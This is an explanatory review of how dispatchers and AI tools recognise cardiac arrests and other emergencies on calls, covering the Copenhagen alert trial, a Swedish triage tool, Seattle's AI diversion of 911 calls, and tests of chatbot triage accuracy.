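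Riou, Ball and colleagues (2018) found that callers who had already given their reason for ringing tended to hear the scripted prompt "tell me exactly what happened" as a request for something new, so they might not repeat the most important fact. Some dispatchers avoided this by repeating the caller's words back for confirmation.

Once the dispatcher has recognised an arrest, wording seems to affect whether the caller acts. *'We're going to do CPR'* (Riou, Ball and colleagues, 2018) analysed 424 Australian calls. When the dispatcher asked whether callers wanted to do CPR, 43% agreed, compared with 84% when the dispatcher said "we need to do CPR" and 97% with "we are going to do CPR". The dispatchers chose their own words and may have been more tentative with callers who already sounded reluctant, so the true effect is probably smaller. Persistence also helped, with 25 of the 66 callers who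 first declined eventually agreeing.

Firm wording makes it harder for callers to refuse, even when they have a good reason. In *If you miss that first step in the chain of survival*, dispatchers told interviewers they sometimes struggled to know whether to push or accept a refusal. One described a caller who wanted a very old and ill woman to die peacefully instead of being dragged onto the floor for CPR.

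*Experiences, challenges, and best practices of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* cites delays of 18 seconds to recognition and 44 seconds to the start of telephone CPR when caller and dispatcher don't share a first language. An interpreter can join the call, but this also takes time. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues report that after Los Angeles replaced the Medical Priority Dispatch System with its own protocol, callers with limited English gave telephone CPR more often, although dispatchers recognised about the same share of the cardiac arrests they reported.

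### Live video from the caller's phone

Video could let the dispatcher watch the patient's chest instead of relying on the caller to notice and describe the gasps. Many communities have introduced it, but a June 2024 literature search by Juul Grabmayr and colleagues found no study of whether it improves recognition.

The case for video rested on two small Danish studies of security-camera footage. One compared footage of 21 cardiac arrests with the emergency calls and found that the dispatcher's poor mental picture of the scene was a barrier to recognition. In the other, described earlier, the footage differed from what dispatchers had pictured. Neither study shows that dispatchers would do better with live video. The caller also has to open a link and point the camera, which takes time and may occupy a hand needed for compressions. Video might therefore suit calls in which breathing is still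 unclear after the usual questions, or in which a second person can hold the phone.

### How strong is the evidence?

Juul Grabmayr and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of protocols and quality improvement, all of them observational. The only randomised trial they found tested AI alerts, not a change to the questions. Most of the evidence that recognition improved therefore comes from comparing one period with another.

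| Place | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hand on abdomen | 40% | 75% |
| Paris | Hand on abdomen, within a wider programme | 54% | 93% |
| Taiwan | First protocol, with extensive training | 55% | 69% |
| Nara (CPR instructions given) | Doubtful breathing counted as absent | 59% | 77% |
| United States | Counting breaths | 72% | 81% |
| Southern Denmark | Strict use of the existing protocol | 82% | 93% |

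Recognition improved most at the two centres where it had been lowest. Centres with poor results have more room to improve, and more reason to retrain staff and review calls at the same time. Some would have improved anyway, because an unusually bad sample tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Meanwhile, dispatchers in King County used the ordinary two questions and recognised 90% of the cardiac arrests in unconscious patients.

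This may be why Malta Hansen, Juul Grabmayr and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization of Dispatcher Assisted (DA)-recognition of OHCA*, concluded for ILCOR that no strategy had shown better results than the two questions. They saw no reason to change ILCOR's 2020 advice to look for ways to raise sensitivity. Their conclusion is a fair one to draw from comparisons between centres, but it gives little weight to Singapore, where false alarms fell as recognition rose. The hand check most deserves a proper trial.

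Such a trial would face practical objections. Vaillancourt and colleagues decided against randomising their video because an ethics board might object to withholding it, and because most sites would join only if they received it in time. Randomising the order in which centres start would address both concerns, since every centre would eventually get the change.

A trial would need to measure time as well as recognition. By 2018, Paris dispatchers had easily passed the American Heart Association's 75% target for recognition, but they still took longer than international guidelines recommend to recognise an arrest and start telephone CPR.

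The hand check may also become more useful. The European Resuscitation Council's 2025 guidelines advise people to call before they check the person's breathing, so more callers will do the check with a dispatcher on the line who can tell them where to put their hand and what to count.

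## What happened when AI listened to emergency calls?

In Copenhagen, AI software recognised more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did, but showing dispatchers its alerts had no clear benefit in a randomised trial. A different tool, which helps dispatchers choose between patients waiting for an ambulance, showed a small benefit in a Swedish trial. Seattle uses AI to identify callers who may not need an ambulance, but the city has not yet published figures on what happens to those callers.

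### How the software turns speech into a probability

The Danish company Corti built the Copenhagen software as a chain of machine-learning models. One transcribes the call, and another, called a classifier, uses the transcript to estimate the probability that the patient is in cardiac arrest. Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, trained the classifier on recorded calls, each labelled to show whether the patient had been in arrest. Nobody gave the software a list of warning signs, so it may rely on any pattern of words that is more common in arrest calls, including patterns that are not in any protocol.

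During a live call, the software recalculates the probability every second from everything said so far. In an invented call, a man says his wife has collapsed, and the estimate is 4%. It rises to 15% when he says she won't wake up, then falls to 8% when he says she is breathing. When the dispatcher asks what the breathing sounds like, he says she snores every now and then, and the estimate jumps to 40%. If the threshold is 30%, this jump triggers the alert. Crossing the threshold once is enough to trigger the alert, so a long and confusing call gives the software more chances to raise a false alarm.

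Before trying the software on live calls, the researchers tested it on recordings from 2014, which included 918 arrests.

| | Software recognised | Software missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised | 655 | 10 | 665 |
| Dispatcher missed | 117 | 136 | 253 |
| Total | 772 | 146 | 918 |

The 117 arrests that only the software recognised are the best argument for using it. Someone saw the patient collapse in 61% of them, compared with 49% of the arrests that dispatchers recognised, so these patients probably had a better than average chance of survival. In a third of the 117, the caller couldn't reach the patient or had to leave the phone to do so, which was about twice as common as in the arrests that dispatchers recognised.

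The software missed only ten of the arrests that dispatchers caught, but some of its detections may have depended on the dispatchers. It analyses both sides of the conversation, so once a dispatcher has recognised an arrest and told the caller to push on the chest, those words could be enough to trigger a detection.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the software was usually first, taking a median of 44 seconds to recognise an arrest against 54 for the dispatchers. But part of that lead may come from how the researchers measured it. They counted an arrest as recognised when the dispatcher or caller mentioned an arrest, CPR or a defibrillator. A dispatcher who suspected an arrest for ten seconds before saying so would appear ten seconds slower than they were.

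### The Copenhagen trial

Copenhagen's emergency service ran the software on live calls from September 2018 to December 2019. The service received 226,130 calls in that time, but the software processed only three-quarters of them because the servers were too small. It flagged 5,847 calls as suspected cardiac arrests, of which 5,242 were eligible for the trial. For each eligible call, a computer decided at random whether to show the dispatcher an alert. According to the trial's registration, reproduced in MedPath's *Machine Learning Assisted Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Emergency Calls*, the alert read "Suspect cardiac arrest". Dispatchers could ignore it, but if they accepted it, they were to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately.

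Most of the flagged calls (4,283) were not cardiac arrests. Blomberg and colleagues excluded these, along with calls in which someone had already started CPR and a few smaller groups, which left 654 confirmed cardiac arrests.

| | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert suppressed (336 arrests) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
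| Dispatcher gave CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time to CPR instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For recognition, the P value was 0.15: if the alerts had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. Judging by the counts, the true effect could plausibly be between a loss of about two percentage points and a gain of about seven. The trial therefore rules out a large improvement in these calls, but not a modest one.

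### Why the alerts made so little difference

Dispatchers in the trial had little room to improve. They recognised 90.5% of its cardiac arrests without seeing an alert, compared with 77.5% of all cardiac arrests during the same period. The trial included only arrests that the software had flagged, and a call with enough evidence for the software usually has enough for a dispatcher. Even if dispatchers had acted on every alert, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 percentage points, less than the ten-point gain that Blomberg and colleagues had used to plan the size of the trial.

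Dispatchers missed 22 of the 318 cardiac arrests in the alert group. They would have missed about 30 if the alerts had made no difference. The alerts may have prevented about eight misses, but this could also be chance.

Testing alerts only on calls that trigger them is reasonable, but it leaves out a possible harm. In everyday use, a dispatcher who sees no alert knows that the software hasn't detected an arrest, and might be reassured. The software misses about 15% of arrests, and in those calls the reassurance would be false. In the trial, the lack of an alert was weaker evidence against an arrest, because the computer suppressed half of the alerts.

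The dispatchers also seem to have largely ignored the alerts. On average, they recognised an arrest 20 seconds after an alert appeared. When the computer suppressed the alert, they recognised the arrest 22 seconds after it would have appeared. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that the dispatchers had not complied with the alerts, and wrote that the research team should have given the dispatchers more training.

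Training might not have been enough, because the alert didn't show dispatchers what had triggered it. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* uses the Copenhagen software as its example of a tool that doesn't explain its predictions. A dispatcher who has just been told that the patient is breathing can't tell whether the software has picked up an important phrase or misheard one. If the alert displayed the words "can't wake him" and "snoring", the dispatcher would know what to ask about next, though the trial didn't test such an alert.

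Most alerts were also false (2,122 of the 2,581 that dispatchers saw, or 82%). Alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding because alarms are so frequent, probably wasn't the problem, since the whole centre saw only about five alerts a day. A more likely problem is that the alerts were least reliable when the dispatcher didn't already suspect a cardiac arrest, which is the only time an alert could help identify one. In those cases, perhaps one alert in 20 or 30 was real, so dispatchers who trusted their own judgement over the software's would nearly always have found that they were right.

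The dispatchers should arguably have acted on the alerts anyway, because a 3–5% chance of cardiac arrest is well above the 1% at which telephone CPR seems worthwhile. But the trial's instructions only let them ignore the alert or send the full cardiac arrest response. Asking the caller again about the patient's breathing would have taken a few seconds, and would have been a reasonable response to an alert that was probably false but too dangerous to dismiss.

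### Faster recognition in Sweden

Software trained on Swedish calls was also faster than dispatchers. *Race against time*, a doctoral thesis (Byrsell, 2024), reports that it recognised 36% of 851 cardiac arrests within the first minute, compared with 25% for dispatchers. Its median recognition time was 72 seconds, compared with 94 for dispatchers. Overall, it recognised only slightly more arrests, 86% compared with 84%.

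The Swedish comparison used past calls, and the dispatchers never saw the software's predictions. It therefore shows how much earlier an alert could appear, but not whether dispatchers would act on it. Because it included only cardiac arrests, it also can't show how many false alarms would come with the extra speed.

The thesis also uses 936 Swedish arrest calls to estimate how many more patients would survive with a faster response. Byrsell calculated that 25 more would have survived if dispatchers had recognised every arrest within 60 seconds, and 73 more if every patient had received the first compression within 90 seconds. Both estimates assume that delay causes the lower survival seen in slower calls, and the second includes the benefit of earlier recognition. The median time was 113 seconds to recognition and 240 seconds to the first compression, so more than half the delay came after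 the dispatcher had recognised the arrest, when an alert about a suspected arrest could no longer help.

The Copenhagen results suggest the same. In both groups, dispatchers gave no CPR instructions in about 30% of the arrests they recognised. Only about one caller in ten was away from the patient, so distance can explain only some of these cases.

Sweden later gave its dispatchers training and a new decision support system called STEP. Among 958 cardiac arrests, the share of patients who received compressions under a dispatcher's instructions rose from 61% to 75%, and the median time to the first compression fell from 240 to 200 seconds. But ambulances left later, after 110 seconds instead of 88. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed to these results. Still, the apparent gain of 40 seconds is twice what Copenhagen's dispatchers would have gained by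 acting on every alert as soon as it appeared.

### Which arrests the software missed

*When the machine is wrong* (Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) examined the errors the Copenhagen software made during the trial period. In 31% of the cardiac arrests the software missed, the caller had described a different condition. In 28%, the caller had said the patient was breathing normally, and in 23% there was a language barrier.

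The software can miss cardiac arrests for the same reasons dispatchers do. If the caller mistakes gasping for normal breathing, the text that reaches the classifier contains the mistake too. This may be why the software caught fewer than half of the arrests that dispatchers missed. Of the 918 arrests in the 2014 recordings, it caught 117 that dispatchers had missed, but the software and the dispatchers both missed another 136.

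When there is a language barrier, the caller may not find the right words, and the speech recognition may get the words wrong. The 23% doesn't show how much a language barrier raises the risk of a miss, because that also depends on how common such barriers were among the arrests the software caught.

### What other research has tested

The Copenhagen trial is still unusual. For *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) searched for studies published between January 2021 and August 2026 and found 18, of which only two were randomised trials. In 11 of the others, researchers developed a model and tested it on past data, and all 11 studies had a high risk of bias.

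None of the 11 included external validation, which means testing a model on independent data, such as calls from another dispatch centre. A model can learn the habits of one centre, such as the order in which its dispatchers ask questions, and do worse elsewhere.

None of them checked calibration either, which is whether the predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. A model can rank patients perfectly by risk and still be poorly calibrated. If it gives a 2% risk to a group of patients of whom only 0.5% are in arrest, a centre with a 1% threshold will act on all of them when it should have acted on none.

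Some of the results are less encouraging than they first appear. Lee and colleagues report that a model from Singapore, by Wang and colleagues, assigned 60.8% of patients to the correct one of three urgency levels, compared with 47.6% for call-centre specialists. The model over-triaged fewer patients than the specialists did (31.1% compared with 45.7%) but under-triaged more (8.1% compared with 6.7%). It avoided about ten cases of over-triage for every additional case of under-triage, which is an improvement only if sending too much help to ten patients is worse than sending too little to one.

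Small samples are another problem. A South African model was right in 19 of its 20 test cases (95%), but with so few cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 75%.

Speech recognition is a weak point for any system that works from audio. In Brazil, Costa and colleagues compared three speech models on emergency calls, and even the best had a word error rate of 42%. Nun and colleagues reached 16% on simulated French calls by training a model on the same kind of speech, compared with 36% for Whisper, a general-purpose speech model. A classifier can tolerate many errors in unimportant words, but missing the "not" in "not breathing" could reverse its conclusion.

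Research on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, is further behind. Only two of the 18 studies used one as the main model. In one, GPT-4o mini chose the most urgent of four ambulance requests and agreed with paramedics 76.5% of the time. The other used GPT-4o to simulate conversations between callers and dispatchers. Both models date from 2024, and much more capable ones have since replaced them, so we can infer little from these results about what current models could do on an emergency call.

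The review probably missed some relevant work. Lee and colleagues excluded conference papers and preprints, where much AI research first appears. Their 18 studies also don't include the Bergen stroke model described earlier. But the main gap is the lack of evidence about what happens to patients when dispatchers use these systems, and more studies of past calls would not fill it.

### A trial of which patient goes first

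In the second randomised trial, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) tested a tool for choosing who gets an ambulance when only one is free and several patients with less urgent problems are waiting. The trial took place at two dispatch centres in central Sweden, where nurses had already judged that none of the patients needed an ambulance with lights and sirens.

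The tool uses the patient's age and sex, the answers recorded during triage, and words from the nurse's notes, but not the call audio. From these it estimates four risks, including the chances that the ambulance crew will find something abnormal and that the patient will need a fast journey to hospital, and combines them into one score. When an ambulance became available, the dispatcher selected the waiting patients and pressed a button. In half the cases, chosen at random, the screen then marked the patient with the highest score.

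The researchers judged each choice using the National Early Warning Score, which hospitals and ambulance crews calculate from vital signs such as pulse, temperature and level of consciousness. They counted a decision as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest score or one tied for it. The trial covered 1,245 decisions about 2,764 patients.

| Method of choosing | Correct decisions |
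|---|---|
| At random | 55.7% |
| Dispatchers without the tool | 62.5% |
| Dispatchers with the tool | 68.3% |
| Always following the tool (estimated) | 72.2% |

The tool improved roughly one decision in 17. The first row gives context for the others, because dispatchers working without the tool were only about seven percentage points better than chance. Choosing between patients who all seem fairly well is difficult over the phone. The tool favoured patients with breathing difficulty, patients with an infection or fever, and older people with general complaints more often than dispatchers did. Dispatchers elsewhere tend to underestimate the danger in some types of call, including those about infection and general weakness.

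These dispatchers usually followed the advice, unlike those in Copenhagen. They chose the patient with the tool's highest score 80.9% of the time when they could see the score and 54.0% when they couldn't. The Swedish dispatchers may have been more willing to follow the advice because they asked for it when they had to choose a patient, and following it did not require an extra ambulance. In Copenhagen, the alert interrupted a conversation, often contradicted what the dispatcher believed, and called for a large response.

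The screen showed whether the tool had high or low confidence in its recommendation. Dispatchers followed the recommendation about equally often in either case, even though the estimated accuracy of always following it was 78.5% when confidence was high and 67.4% when it was low.

The evidence for a benefit is fragile. The P value was 0.047, just under the usual limit of 0.05, and Spangler and colleagues acknowledge that filling in the missing vital signs again from a different random starting point can raise it above 0.05. They stopped at 1,245 decisions instead of the planned 1,500 because the study had to be included in a doctoral thesis. Some dispatchers may also have repeated a comparison when the computer didn't show them the recommendation, which would undermine the randomisation. Lee and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias.

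The trial also used vital signs as its outcome, so it doesn't show that any patient recovered better with the tool. The median time from comparing the patients to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with the tool and 202 seconds without it, although the researchers had not planned this analysis.

### Seattle's use of AI to send fewer ambulances

The Seattle Fire Department uses Corti's software to find callers who may not need an ambulance straight away. The software listens to all of the city's 911 medical calls, according to *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026), an investigation for The Seattle Times. When it detects a call that seems suitable for a nurse line, it prompts the dispatcher to transfer the caller. The department began using these live prompts in December 2023. Before that, it used Corti's AI only to check the quality of completed calls.

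The nurses work at a Texas call centre run by American Medical Response, the city's ambulance contractor. They can give advice, arrange a video consultation, send the patient to a clinic by car or order an ambulance. Diverting minor cases can keep ambulances free for other patients. But since 2022, ambulances ordered by the nurses have been exempt from the city's limits on response times, and the city doesn't track how long those patients wait.

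A mistaken prompt in Seattle can delay an ambulance for someone who needs it, whereas a false alert in Copenhagen could send one to someone who didn't. If delaying help for a seriously ill patient is 99 times as bad as sending an unnecessary ambulance, the department should divert callers only when the chance of serious illness is below 1%. Checking that the rate is this low would require following up many diverted patients, because even if none of 300 turned out to be seriously ill, the true rate could still be about 1%.

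The prompts seem to have changed what dispatchers do. In a 2024 Corti news release, Michael Sayre, the department's medical director and a co-author of the Copenhagen trial, credited the technology with a 50% rise in calls sent to the nurse line. The department later corrected the figure to 32%. Sayre had also hoped that dispatchers would start using the nurse line at similar rates, but according to Beekman, that didn't happen. Whether a caller was sent to a nurse still depended partly on who answered. Sayre nevertheless said in 2025 that the next step was to use the system for more serious calls.

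#### The dispute over disclosure

The department did not tell callers that AI was analysing their calls. The city also never reviewed the system under its surveillance ordinance, which covers technologies that observe or analyse people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued that someone wrongly diverted from the 911 system has a right to know how it happened. Callers can't avoid the software, because they have no alternative to 911 in an emergency.

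The department's main defence is that dispatchers make every decision and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. Corti adds that its contract bars it from using Seattle's calls to train models for other customers. Leaving the decision to dispatchers is a safeguard, but its strength depends on how often they follow the prompts. Dispatchers in Copenhagen mostly carried on as before, while those in the Swedish trial followed the tool four times out of five. If the prompts caused much of the 32% rise in Seattle, dispatchers there often follow them too.

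In November 2026, EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) reported that a 2019 memo warned that the AI could introduce bias based on accent, disability and race. The department had not addressed the warning when it began using live prompts four years later. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) reported that the memo came from a city technology officer. Experts called on the department to suspend the system until a public evaluation is complete.

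The warning about accents matters more for a system that diverts callers than for one that alerts dispatchers. If the Copenhagen software can't recognize what a caller says, the dispatcher gets no alert and handles the call as they would have without the software. In Seattle, if the software misrecognizes a warning sign, a sick patient's call could look suitable for the nurse line. Seattle has not published results by accent or language, so it is unclear whether this happens.

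#### What the city has done, and what it knows about harm

When city council members questioned the fire department in September 2026, its chief, Harold Scoggins, told them that dispatchers remained in control. Council member Rob Saka insisted that they must stay in control, according to KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026). Beekman's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* reports that Bob Kettle, who chairs the public safety committee, wants the city to track waits for ambulances ordered by nurses and consider time limits for them. The contractor would have to agree, because it signed a new five-year contract in 2025. The mayor's office had already promised a public framework for the city's use of AI, including a review of existing systems.

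The best-known case of harm on the nurse line happened more than a year before the live prompts began. Pamela Hogan, 71, called 911 in 2022 and waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after a dispatcher transferred her to the nurses. She never received care and was later found dead in her apartment. Her estate sued the city and American Medical Response, which settled in the summer of 2026. The exemption from response times that applied to her ambulance is still in place, and the prompts now send more callers into the same system.

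Nobody has publicly shown that a prompt harmed a patient, but the city couldn't easily detect such harm. In May 2026, the department had no figures on whether the AI was improving outcomes for callers. By September, officials said that the University of Washington was evaluating the system. To determine whether the AI affects outcomes, the evaluation would need to measure how many diverted patients later needed an ambulance or a hospital bed, how long they waited, and whether those results differed from those of similar patients before December 2023. Counting only transfers, or how often dispatchers accepted prompts, would not be enough.

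### How many 911 centres use AI

Other US centres are adopting AI, often for less risky work. Boston's ambulance service has used Corti's software to review completed calls. In Washington state, Snohomish and Kitsap counties recently put AI voice agents on their non-emergency lines, and GeekWire reports a similar system in the Tri-Cities area. Snohomish's agency also uses an AI assistant during emergency calls.

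*Survey* (Carey, 2026) reported in December that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI. That figure includes both centres that depend on AI every day and centres that are only considering it, so it doesn't measure how many callers AI already affects. The 740 emergency communications professionals surveyed wanted AI to start with routine tasks such as transcribing calls, translating and handling non-emergency lines, and broadly agreed that it would never replace human staff.

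## Do chatbots tell people when they need emergency care?

Chatbots usually recognise a well-known emergency, such as a stroke, when a single message describes it fully. They are less reliable when the danger comes from how a condition is developing, or when people describe the case in their own words. In the most widely reported test, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, but those emergencies involved only two medical conditions. On the same cases, other models missed between 17% and 50%, depending on how they had to answer.

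Dispatchers can overrule the software that analyzes their calls, but a chatbot's advice goes straight to the patient, who may have nobody else to ask.

### The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it two days later and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). They wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results and vital signs. They sent the chatbot each of these 60 cases in 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting to care, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms.

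That produced 960 responses, each of which had to give one of four levels of urgency. Three doctors had already decided which levels were right, accepting two neighbouring levels for half of the vignettes and only one for the rest. The table shows the results for the vignettes with one right answer.

| Right answer | Vignettes | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93% |
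| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 48% |

In 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient, advising them to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. It also advised many people with minor problems to see a doctor, but sent none of them to an emergency department.

The four emergency vignettes covered only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one response, the chatbot noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of failing breathing, but then treated his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. It made no errors on ketoacidosis when the message gave only symptoms, but five in 16 when the message also gave blood results, some of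 which it called reassuring.

A reviewer pointed out in the study's *Peer Review File* (2026) that sixteen variants of one vignette are nearly the same case, so the 64 responses provide much less evidence than 64 separate emergencies would. In late January, the researchers added four textbook emergencies: stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Including these, it under-triaged in about one in six emergency responses. Neither figure is an estimate of how often it misses emergencies in general, because both depend on which conditions the researchers chose.

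The difference between the two sets of cases is more informative than either rate alone. Dispatchers also do well with familiar warning signs and less well with emergencies that lack them, such as a heart attack without chest pain. In the asthma case, the danger was that the patient had used his inhaler four times without relief and was getting worse.

### When someone plays down the symptoms

In half of the variants, the message included someone's opinion, such as a friend saying that it was nothing serious. These remarks made a difference in the vignettes where the doctors had accepted two levels. ChatGPT Health's recommendation differed from its usual one in 32 of 240 responses with a remark (13.3%), compared with 8 of 240 without one (3.3%). After accounting for differences between vignettes, Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 (plausible range 3.7 to 36.6). The raw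 counts give about 4.5.

Only 21 of the 40 changed recommendations were less urgent, although the study's summary describes the result as a shift towards less urgent care when family or friends minimise the symptoms. Some of the remarks raised a false alarm instead of offering false reassurance, which may explain many of the other 19 changes. Of the 32 changes that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the doctors accepted, and the remarks had no significant effect on vignettes with one right answer.

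The test therefore shows that other people's opinions can sway the chatbot in borderline cases, but not that reassurance made it miss clear emergencies. A caller's wrong diagnosis can mislead a dispatcher in a similar way. A relative who has watched the patient all day may have noticed something useful, so a chatbot shouldn't ignore such remarks altogether. It could ask what the relative saw and base its advice on that.

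### How much of the 52% comes from the format?

The Mount Sinai prompt told ChatGPT Health to choose a letter from A to D, to use only the information in the message, and not to ask questions. DHInsights reports that an OpenAI spokesperson objected that the tool is meant for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the format matters. The researchers gave one variant of each of the 60 vignettes to six models available by spring 2026, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used the original prompt, the original wording without the answer instructions, and a rewrite in a patient's style. The models answered the rewrite once in free text and once with a single letter. A doctor checked that the rewrites kept the facts and the urgency,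 and the team replaced eight that didn't. Two AI models sorted the free-text answers into the four levels.

| Wording and answer format | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triaged, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, letter | 82% | 17% |
| Original wording, free text | 81% | 35% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 79% | 50% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84% | 21% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the rate of missed emergencies tripled between the first row and the third. All of the under-triaged free-text answers on these vignettes were rated one level too low, at "within 24–48 hours". Most were more urgent than that label suggests. For ketoacidosis without blood results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check.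 The AI judges chose the lower level because the scale has no level for "today" and they were instructed to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions.

By a keyword count, 60% of the 720 free-text answers to the patient-style messages made going to the emergency department depend on information the model didn't have, as did 34 of the 48 answers to the four emergency vignettes.

A conditional answer is sensible if the patient can do the check and will act on the result. A dispatcher may similarly ask a caller to put a hand on the patient's abdomen, but stays on the line to hear what the caller felt. A chatbot's user may not own a glucose meter, may feel too ill to use it, and may never send a second message. Neither study measured what patients would do with the advice.

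Doctors also disagree about whether the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department. The three Mount Sinai doctors had agreed that he did, but a doctor who audited 23 of the models' answers, and rated 20 as safe, did not think so. One doctor's audit of a small sample, which the researchers had filled with difficult cases, can't settle that disagreement. If the Mount Sinai doctors are right, the asthma failure is real and not limited to ChatGPT Health, because in every format the six models sent the symptom-only version to the emergency department no more than a third of the time.

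Free text can also make the results look better. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25, while two Claude models scored 25 in both formats. Fraile Navarro and colleagues first argued that models perform better in natural conversation, but withdrew that general claim after the larger replication. They acknowledge that some of the gap may come from different advice as well as different scoring, because the models wrote a new answer for each format.

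The 17% and 52% rates aren't directly comparable either. The six models were tested on one variant of each emergency vignette, and ChatGPT Health on 16. Of the four variants used in both tests, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one. The replication shows that the published rate depends heavily on the test's design, which is a good reason not to quote it as the rate at which chatbots miss emergencies. The replication doesn't show that ChatGPT Health handles emergencies well, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test it in Australia, where it wasn't available.

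### Psychiatric emergencies

ChatGPT Health has a separate safeguard for suicide risk, a banner that links to the 988 crisis line in the United States. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and the banner appeared for only four. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message included only symptoms, but in none when the message also included normal blood results. Normal blood results are no evidence that a person is safe.

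A larger test found fewer missed emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau et al., 2026) tested 15 chatbots in late March 2026 on 112 psychiatric vignettes, split evenly across four levels of urgency. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%, with a plausible range of 1.8% to 15.9%. As in the Mount Sinai test, the chatbot recommended being seen within 24–48 hours in every missed case.

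The task was easier than a real conversation. An AI model wrote the messages, which were typically more than 500 words long, and had instructions to include every fact needed to judge the urgency. Someone in a crisis is unlikely to write that much or to know which facts matter. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes its own health chatbot and paid for the clinicians' ratings.

The chatbots missed these emergencies for reasons similar to those in the asthma case. They often recognised that a person was getting much worse or could no longer keep themselves safe, but advised waiting because the textbook signs, suicidal intent and violence, were absent.

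Of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent. When people could have waited a day or two, the chatbots sent them for immediate assessment almost half the time. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to overestimate urgency more often. All the chatbots ranked the cases by urgency in much the same order, and they differed mostly in where they set the thresholds between urgency levels. When the researchers adjusted those thresholds for each chatbot, accuracy improved without making the chatbots miss more emergencies. They tested this on newly written messages about the same vignettes, so the adjustment might not work as well on new cases.

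Letting the chatbots answer more freely made little difference here. In a second run, they had to give one sentence of advice, including when to seek care, without seeing the four levels. They still recommended immediate assessment in 96% of emergencies. A single sentence leaves less room for the conditional plans that lowered the scores in the replication by Fraile Navarro and colleagues.

### What a chatbot's stated confidence is worth

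Weilnhammer and colleagues also had each chatbot rate its own confidence. The rating was "high" in all 23 missed emergencies, but it was also "high" in 95.6% of all answers, so it is useless as a warning. Even if confidence were unrelated to accuracy, all 23 errors would carry a high rating about a third of the time, so this result doesn't show that the chatbots were especially sure of themselves when they were wrong.

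ChatGPT Health gave its confidence as a percentage, which varied more but was hardly more useful. It averaged 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones, according to the *Peer Review File*. Even that small gap seems to come from some vignettes being easier than others. Among responses to the same vignette, higher confidence did not go with better advice.

The Swedish dispatch tool's confidence ratings were more informative. A developer could check whether a chatbot's confidence is also informative before displaying it. Displaying it without that check could do harm, because users take confidence as evidence. In the experiment described next, one participant explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

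### When people describe the case themselves

The tests so far gave the chatbot a complete case. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested what happens when a person has to describe the case to the chatbot. Between August and October 2024, they gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios and asked what kind of care the patient needed and which conditions might explain the symptoms. They randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, which could use anything else. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

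Given the full scenario directly, the chatbots nearly always named a relevant condition. Much of that was lost once a person was involved.

| Who named a relevant condition | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chatbot given the full scenario | 95% |
| Chatbot during a conversation with a participant | 69% |
| Participant in their final answer | under 35% |

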